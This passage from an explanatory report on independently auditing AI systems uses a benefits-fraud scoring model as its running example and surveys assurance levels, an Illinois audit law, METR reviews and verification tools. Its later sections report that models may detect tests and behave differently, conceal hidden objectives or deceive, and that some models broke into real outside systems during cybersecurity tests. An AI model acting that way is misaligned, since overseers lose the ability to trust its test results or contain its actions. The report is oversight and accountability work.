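| Needless investigations push at most 300 households a year into arrears | 57,000 applications × 4.1% × 10% = 234 households |
| The agency uses the version that the company tested | A manager signed the release record |
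| The agency would notice if the model got worse | A monthly alarm tracks precision |

For each piece of evidence, the auditor looks for a way it could be true and the claim still false. The first claim rests on a real measurement, so the auditor reruns the test. If the scoring model has not changed, it should give the same 390 mistaken flags on the same files. If it does, the company counted correctly, but the files may differ from those the agency receives now. The auditor therefore also needs a random sample of recent files, with answers from the agency's own investigators.

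The second claim fails. The impact ratio counts everyone who is not flagged, while the agency's limit concerns people whose applications are in order. When the auditor splits the mistaken flags by group, group B's false-positive rate is 7.3%, as estimated earlier. The margin of error is 1.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain why the rate exceeds the 5% limit.

The third claim depends on the estimate that one late payment in ten leads to arrears. Suppose the auditor asks where this came from and learns that the agency followed up 200 households, of which 20 fell behind. The margin of error is

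1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 4.2 points

so the true share could be as high as 14.2%. The model would then harm about 330 households a year instead of 234, which is above the ceiling. The claim may well be true, but a sample of 200 households cannot establish it.

The fourth claim needs evidence from the agency's records. The fifth has a gap because, as noted earlier, an alarm based on precision does not count the errors the model misses.

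A safety case of this kind fails if any of its necessary claims is false. If the auditor were 95% confident in each of the five claims, and the possible mistakes were unrelated, the chance that all five are true would be only 0.95⁵, or 77%. Here the auditor must report that the company has not supported its main claim, because the model breaks the limit for group B. The company could repair the model and submit a new case. Rewriting the claim to leave out group B would make the argument valid again, but the agency would have no reason to accept the narrower claim.

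### Sampling the records

A signature on a release record does not show which model is running, because someone may have changed the model or the cut-off afterwards. To find out, the auditor replays past decisions:

1. The auditor gets a list of all decisions from the agency's payment system. The company's own log could be missing awkward cases.
2. The auditor draws records from the list at random.
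3. A sealed copy of the audited version scores the stored inputs again.
4. The auditor compares the new score and decision with the logged ones.

Suppose that 5% of logged decisions differ from those the audited version produces. The chance that a random record matches is 0.95, so the chance that 59 random records all match is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A sample of 59 therefore reveals at least one mismatch with 95% probability. For a mismatch rate *d*, the number of records needed is

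n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *d*)

rounded up. If 1% of decisions differ, the auditor needs 299 records, as in the red-teaming calculation, and if 0.1% differ, 2,995.

Even if every sampled decision matches the audited version, other decisions may have come from a different one. After 59 matches and no mismatches, up to 5% of all decisions could still plausibly differ, or 3,000 a year at an agency with 60,000 applications. After 299 matches, the limit falls to 1%, or 600 a year.

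Because the model flags only 7% of applications, a random sample of 59 contains about four flagged ones. If the mismatches were confined to 5% of the flagged applications, they would make up 0.35% of all decisions, and the sample would have about a 19% chance of including one. The auditor should therefore draw separate samples of 59 flagged and 59 unflagged applications.

A single mismatch is a reason to look for the cause. The cause may be harmless, such as a caseworker correcting a typing error after the model had scored the application. If 3 of 299 records differ, the best estimate of the mismatch rate is 1%, but the true rate could be between about 0.2% and 2.9%.

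Replaying decisions can reveal that the model has changed, but not that the application form has. In the earlier example of the missing address question, the stored inputs would contain the same blank, so the sealed copy would reproduce every score even though the change to the form had altered 3.25% of decisions. The auditor therefore also has to compare some stored inputs with the original applications.

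If the system uses a language model, the auditor has to run the sealed copy several times on each record to measure how often its outputs differ from one another, and treat differences from the log as a sign of a different version only if they occur more often than that.

### Levels of assurance

The report should let a reader judge how much the auditor could have missed. For the benefits model, it might state that all 299 randomly selected decisions matched the audited version's output, that group B's false-positive rate was above the limit, and that the auditor did not see the training data. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but no say over the conclusions.

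Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI company deserves. The last column gives their expectations in January 2026.

| Level | Length | Main access | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, internal safety documents, interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026 |
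| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on the company's statements and can conclude little about anything beyond the system they test. They might find that a model gives dangerous instructions or that a safeguard plainly does not work. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's internal tests and use statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the deployed one. Audits at either level can uncover honest mistakes but are unlikely to expose deliberate fraud. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at AAL-4, partly by testing computer hardware for tampering.

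An auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are bad, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. The paper's dates for the two higher levels are forecasts about methods that did not yet work in practice.

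Two of the ideas would also suit ordinary high-impact systems. Auditors would state the level of assurance in every report, and the report's conclusions would lapse when an assumption behind them stopped being true. For example, an audit of the benefits model could expire automatically when the company releases a new version or the agency changes its form.

### Illinois's audit duty

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the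 previous year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. A framework is the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The developer sets the thresholds in this plan, so the auditor is largely checking whether the developer did what it promised. The Act does not cover errors in benefits or hiring decisions.

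Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The Act does not mention access to the model's parameters, so auditors and developers may disagree about whether they are "reasonably necessary".

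The signed report must explain any material departure from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Redactions may protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so the officials who enforce the Act may see less than the auditor did.

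A developer that does not get the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. For a company that barely qualifies, that maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. California and New York have similar laws on frameworks and incident reports but do not require an annual audit.

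### Who pays and accredits auditors?

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. These rules prevent a bonus for a favorable report, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The same problem arises in New York, where employers or vendors hire the bias auditors, and in the EU, where a provider can usually choose its notified body. EU law makes it harder to shop around by requiring the provider to declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body.

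When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the public does not bear the cost, and the company may open its systems more readily. Company accounts are audited on similar terms. Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but require them to disclose financial relationships, work under standard contracts and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

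A common fund could pay for the audits. Illinois already allows its emergency management agency to charge large developers fees for administering the Act. Similar fees could finance the fund, and the state could assign an auditor to each company. Auditors would then not get more work by being lenient, although the state would need enough expertise to choose auditors well. For the benefits model, the legislature or a public audit office could choose the auditor, so that neither the company nor the fraud department controls the contract.

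An independent auditor also needs the skills to do the audit. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois requires "demonstrated competence" but has no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. They co-founded an AI assurance company, so they have a commercial interest in who does these audits. They think accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but still have to build AI expertise into their methods, while specialist AI laboratories know how to test models but are not used to certifying compliance.

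Malackowski and Malackowski also think that the Act excludes many of those laboratories because they have research relationships with the developers. This reading seems too strict. The Act bars a financial interest but expressly allows payment for audits, so a joint research project that involves no financial interest would not obviously disqualify a laboratory. The audit report would still have to disclose any conflict of interest the project created.

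iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists several general standards for testing laboratories, inspectors and certifiers as references for a European technical report on assessing AI. An accreditation body can use such standards to check whether a laboratory keeps proper records and manages conflicts of interest, but it also needs to know whether the laboratory can find faults in an AI system.

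For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, and a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. They base this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Such a body could test applicants by giving each a benefits model with five planted faults, such as treating a blank field as zero, and accrediting only those who find enough of them.

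## What auditors cannot verify and what would help

Even a well-accredited auditor cannot confirm every claim a company makes about its model. Some claims depend on facts that nobody recorded, and others concern future events or behaviour that may never appear in a test. The table sorts six common claims about the benefits model, assuming the company and the agency cooperate.

| Claim | Can an auditor verify it today? | Main obstacle |
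|---|---|---|
| It wrongly flags at most 5% of applications without a serious error | Yes, for a past period | Missing ground truth |
| It treats all groups equally | In part | Missing data on applicants, and small groups |
| Caseworkers catch its mistakes | In part | Changes in working conditions |
| The audited model is the one in use | In part | Missing access |
| It will stay accurate | No | Change over time |
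| It has no hidden harmful behaviour | No, unless the model is small enough to read in full | The logic of proving absence |

### Claims about errors, groups and staff

A false-positive rate is easier to verify than sensitivity. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 applications, investigates the 700 that the model flags at the higher cut-off score, and finds that 390 contain no serious error. If *m* of the 9,300 unflagged applications do contain one, the false-positive rate is

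390 / (9,690 − *m*)

The false-positive rate stays at or below 5% unless *m* is above 1,890, which would mean that more than a fifth of the unflagged applications contain a serious error. A small random check can rule that out. Sensitivity depends much more on *m*. If *m* were 400 instead of 190, sensitivity would fall from 62% to 44%, while the false-positive rate would rise only from 4.1% to 4.2%.

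For a hiring model, even the false-positive rate is usually out of reach, because employers rarely have ground truth for the people they reject.

An auditor can only partly verify equal treatment, because the claim covers every group and the auditor can measure only some of them. Suppose the agency wants a false-positive rate for each of the 80 combinations of two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands, and disability or no disability. The 9,500 test applications without a serious error would average 119 per combination, and a measured rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Many combinations would have fewer applications than average, and the agency may never have recorded ethnic origin.

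Auditors can test human oversight by planting files with mistaken flags and counting how many of those flags caseworkers dismiss. The result may no longer hold if the agency later doubles caseloads. Auditors should report the caseload with the result so that later readers can tell whether conditions have changed.

### Claims about identity and the future

An auditor can replay past decisions on a sealed copy of the company's scoring model to check that it is the model the company used. This is much harder when a provider runs a language model on its own computers and shows outsiders only the replies. Even if the model never changes, the provider may change its filters, tools or routing, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. An auditor who tests the system when it is quiet therefore cannot assume that claimants' files take the same route when it is busy.

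Nobody can verify next year's accuracy, but an auditor can check whether the agency would notice a decline. The auditor could feed the monitoring software a month of altered records in which precision has dropped to 28%, then see whether the alarm goes off and the named official orders an investigation. The auditor could also check a claim such as "we will find the cause of an alarm within two weeks."

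### Why queries cannot prove absence

Auditors can prove that a model is able to do something by seeing it succeed once, but they can't prove that it is unable to, however many times it fails. Audits that rely only on queries are therefore good at estimating averages over a known population but poor at detecting rare or unusual behaviour. If the benefits model has 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are more than a billion possible combinations of answers, and a million queries would cover less than 0.1% of them.

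If the score is a weighted sum of those 30 inputs, an auditor with access to the weights can read them all in an afternoon instead. No one can yet do this for a language model with billions of parameters.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) prove in *Fairness Auditing* that a larger audit narrows the possible gap between a system's certified and actual fairness, but that an audit with limited resources cannot guarantee to close it.

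Language models add another difficulty because they may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists this among the limitations in its *Risk Report* (2026). The company argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic bases the argument on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. This evidence is relevant, but none of it directly shows that such misalignment is absent, so an outside reviewer has to judge how strongly it supports the conclusion.

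Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of auditing companies' claims about loss of control. Companies do not usually make structured claims about it that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on published alignment tests. Auditors would then have no agreed standard to apply, however good their access.

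### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly rely on safety claims that behavioural assurance cannot verify. They use "behavioural assurance" to mean evidence from a model's outputs, such as test scores and red teaming. They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party cannot reproduce the check or the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

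Their central term, the audit gap, resembles one from financial auditing, where it means the distance between what auditors can verify and what readers of accounts expect. Seth and Sankarapu define it for each law, standard or guideline by comparing two levels of access:

- *A* is the level that the accepted evidence implicitly assumes;
- *V* is the highest level that independent evaluators could routinely get under voluntary agreements with developers in 2024 and 2025.

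*V* and *A* are positions on a five-step scale of access. The steps, from lowest to highest, are queries alone, documents, partial access to internals, full access, and the powers of a state authority. The audit gap is the distance from *V* up to *A*. If *V* is at least as high as *A*, there is no gap and the instrument is rated green. It is rated amber if secure access arrangements could close the gap, and red if evaluators do not yet use the necessary methods at scale.

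Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 instruments from around the world, sixteen of them amber and three red. The red ones are the EU's rules on high-risk systems, California's SB 53 on frontier AI, and SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that never became law. Singapore's framework, which includes AI Verify, is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour.

They consider behavioural evidence sufficient for limits on bias and robustness and for showing that a capability is present, and often adequate for claims whose failure would have moderate consequences. They reject it only as proof that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. They would therefore consider most of what a benefits agency needs to know testable. "Sufficient" is somewhat generous, because a bias test also requires known answers, group data and some assurance that the tested system is the one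 in use.

### Does the coding hold up?

*Behavioural Assurance* is a position paper that uses its coding to support an argument. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly a judgement about what verifiers ought to be able to obtain. They invite others to repeat it, and several details suggest that it should be repeated.

Only four of the 21 rows were checked against the text of the law or guideline. The other 17 rely on secondary sources, and they include the row on the EU's high-risk rules, which matters most for a benefits model.

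Eight instruments are rated amber even though the coding lists queries as the only access they assume. Independent evaluators already have that access, so under the paper's rule these instruments should be green. The count would then be eight green, eight amber, three red, one mixed and one without a colour, which looks much less like a nearly universal gap.

SB 53 and Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, both have the code for queries plus documents, yet SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. Seth and Sankarapu justify the red by saying that nobody can verify claims about catastrophic risk from such evidence. The colours therefore seem to depend partly on how hard the claims are to prove, a separate question from whether evaluators have the access that the accepted evidence assumes. Two smaller slips are that the United Arab Emirates' strategy is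 amber without any access level, and that four red rows are mentioned in the text where the table has three, apparently because SB 1047 is counted twice.

Seth and Sankarapu's result held when they recoded five of the amber rows. But it holds easily, because an instrument counts as having a gap if even one of the claims behind it is unverifiable, and the researchers often inferred those claims themselves. For example, they say SB 53 requires developers to describe their assessment of catastrophic risk, which a developer could presumably do by admitting that it cannot rule out hidden objectives.

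The rule for *V* also leaves out notified bodies, which have a legal right of access to test data and, as a last resort, to a model's parameters. This omission makes the EU row look worse than it should for biometric systems, but not for a benefits model, because the provider assesses that itself.

None of these faults affects the core argument, which does not depend on the coding. A model that conceals a trait during testing leaves the same test record as one without it, so auditors cannot use the record to distinguish the two. The paper argues this convincingly, but it is a weak measure of how many laws have the problem.

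### Reviewing evidence that the public cannot see

The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and these reviews show what outsiders can learn from confidential material. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

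The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have come away with too favourable a view, and the public still cannot see those examples.

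Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. The right still matters because readers cannot know about a review that a company has vetoed.

An assessment the following month, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, involved deeper access and more secrecy. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

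METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

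These reviewers were willing to disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. Readers of any audit should distinguish between a conclusion that the auditor believes and one that the company has demonstrated.

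It also helps when auditors disclose whether redactions affect their conclusions. METR stated that no redacted information was important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, except where the report noted it. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the full and the redacted drafts, so it could compare them. An auditor of the benefits model could do the same and report whether the missing pages would change a reader's conclusions. The public would still have to trust the auditor's judgment about what was left out, but no longer the company's.

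### What each remedy would make checkable

| Remedy | What an auditor could then check | What would remain unchecked | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident logs | Whether anyone changed or deleted past records | Whether the records were true and complete at the start | Storage and an outside body to hold the codes |
| Fixed model versions | Whether an earlier test still applies | New kinds of application | Slower repairs |
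| Unannounced sampling | How the system and staff perform on ordinary days | Rare events | Inspectors' time, disruption |
| Test sets held by a regulator | Accuracy on cases the vendor has never seen | Accuracy on one agency's own applicants | Investigating thousands of files |
| Secure access to internals | Some narrow claims about how a model works | The absence of every hidden behaviour | Specialists and special hardware |
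| Cryptographic proofs | Which model produced a given answer | Whether that model is any good | Much more computing per answer |

Tamper-evident logs are probably the best value for the benefits agency. Each entry contains a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate all the later codes to hide the change. The agency sends the latest code to an outside body every day, and recalculated codes would not match the outside body's copies. The outside body never sees the applicants' data.

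Even with such a log, an incident can go unnoticed if nobody records it or nobody reads the entry. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and identified three incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company found a fourth incident in a set that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An auditor can therefore help by asking for a complete set of records, even before reading any of them.

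With a fixed model version, a fault stays in place until someone has tested the repair. The contract could make an exception for urgent security fixes and require a retest within a few days.

Unannounced sampling addresses the possibility that an office behaves better when it expects visitors. Suppose caseworkers skip the required review on one working day in ten, whenever the office is short of staff. An inspector who picks 12 days at random has a 72% chance of including at least one such day:

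1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72

The inspector needs to check 29 days for a 95% chance. Visiting on 29 days would be expensive. If the agency keeps tamper-evident logs that include the time spent on each file, the inspector can take most of those days from the past year's records instead.

A test set held by a regulator would let a small agency compare vendors without investigating its own sample first. If a full investigation takes five hours, creating a set of 10,000 files would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 people working for a year. The set would also become less useful with every change to the benefit rules. The regulator should run each vendor's model on the regulator's own computers to keep the files away from vendors. Many agencies could share the cost, though each would still need a smaller sample of its own applications.

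### Secure access and cryptographic proofs

For claims about a model's inner workings, Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which an auditor examines the model inside a secure enclave. This is a protected part of a computer where a program can run on confidential data that the auditor cannot copy. The company makes a narrow claim, such as that the model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons, and supports it with three kinds of evidence:

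1. a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a request is of the forbidden kind;
2. an experiment that disables parts of the model to find out which ones produce the refusals;
3. a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training.

The auditor repeats all three within a fixed computing budget and publishes the result, even if it is negative. An independent body sets the minimum scores in advance, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe.

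Earlier results give some reason for optimism. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-positive rate of 1%. They also cite an exercise in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals were better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to the data. The second result is hard to interpret because the teams differed in more than one kind of access.

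When deception is rare, most of the alarms from a probe with those error rates would be false. If 100 of a million answers are deceptive, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. A negative result shows only that the probe found nothing of the kind it was trained to detect. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a probe can work reliably without revealing the true cause of a behaviour, so they want several kinds of evidence that agree.

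Model size is the other limitation. They consider probes and smaller experiments feasible in enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet the full set of checks for models above 405 billion. A benefits agency that has a choice of models could prefer one small enough to examine.

Cryptographic proofs can establish which model gave an answer without revealing the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), written with several partners, presents a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one exact set of parameters. For each answer, the provider can then produce a proof that the answer came from the committed model. An auditor who has tested that model can use the proofs to confirm that it generated the agency's answers.

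*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for a model with 400 billion parameters. Producing answers with proofs took about 72 times as much GPU capacity as normal use, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. (GPUs are the processors that run most AI models.) A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check.

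That overhead rules out proofs for every message to a popular chatbot, but the benefits agency makes only 60,000 decisions a year. One GPU could process about 110 tokens a second. If each application fitted into 1,024 tokens, a year's proofs would take it about six and a half days:

60,000 × 1,024 / 110 = 559,000 seconds

The proofs would take up a little over a terabyte, which would fit on an ordinary hard disk. Real files with supporting letters would be longer and take more time. But if the provider can produce proofs on request, the auditor needs only a random sample. 299 proofs would take under an hour to create and about an hour and a half to check.

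FlashProve is still a prototype, and its developers do not promise that the published paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match. Even a perfect proof would not show that the application form was complete or that the agency used the right cut-off score.

### Limiting what an unverified model can do

None of these methods proves that a large model has no hidden harmful behaviour. The agency can depend less on that claim by restricting what the model can do. It could keep paying applicants during investigations, block the model from changing any record, and suspend it automatically if it flags more than a set number of applications in a day. An auditor can test each restriction by trying to break it.

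This approach, which researchers call AI control, aims to keep a system safe even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu object that control bounds the risk only while the restrictions hold, whereas laws often concern the model itself. This objection matters little for the benefits agency, because a claimant cares whether the payment arrives, and the agency can guarantee that without knowing what the model would do if it had more power.

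Restrictions are harder to apply to a system whose value depends on broad powers, such as an agent that writes and runs its own software. They also do little against a slight bias spread over thousands of ordinary flags, so the agency still needs the tests for discrimination.

### Trade secrets, privacy and expense

Companies object that auditors with deep access could leak their trade secrets, which is a real risk, especially where competitors would pay a lot for details of how a developer trains its models. But Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. An audit can use the same precautions, such as letting only some auditors read the most sensitive documents, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

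Secrecy can also serve the public. If the agency published the weights of its fraud model, some applicants would adjust their forms to avoid a flag. This is a good reason to withhold the weights from the public, but not from an auditor. It also does not justify hiding error rates, because knowing that the model wrongly flags 7.3% of group B's correct applications would not help anyone cheat.

The privacy objection is harder to answer, because several of the remedies involve keeping more personal data for longer. A regulator with 10,000 complete benefit files would be an attractive target for thieves, and a log that lets auditors replay decisions must contain what applicants submitted. The agency can reduce these risks by running the auditor's program on its own computers and releasing only totals. It can also delete old files but keep their codes in the log, which would show that a record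 existed without revealing its contents. No one can replay a decision after its file is deleted, though, so the agency has to keep files long enough for applicants to appeal and auditors to sample.

Expense is the most common objection, and it is partly justified for frontier AI companies. METR spent eleven weeks assessing one subject at one company, and the work took more than half a year of one person's time. An audit of the benefits model would be much smaller. Two people working for eight weeks would spend 640 hours on it, the same time as 128 investigations at five hours each. At the higher cut-off score, the agency carries out more than 2,300 needless investigations a year, so the audit would save as much staff time as it took within a year if it led to a fix that prevented about one in eighteen of them.

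Small vendors would find the cost harder to bear, especially if every customer commissioned its own audit. Customers could instead share one audit of the model, and each agency could pay only for the checks that depend on its own applicants, form and staff.

Spending more does not help when no available method can show whether a claim is true. Seth and Sankarapu accept that if their pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask companies to prove. In a contract for a language model, for example, the agency could replace a promise that the model has no hidden behaviour with a required list of the behaviours the company looked for, the methods and hours it used, and the smallest failure rate each test would probably have caught.
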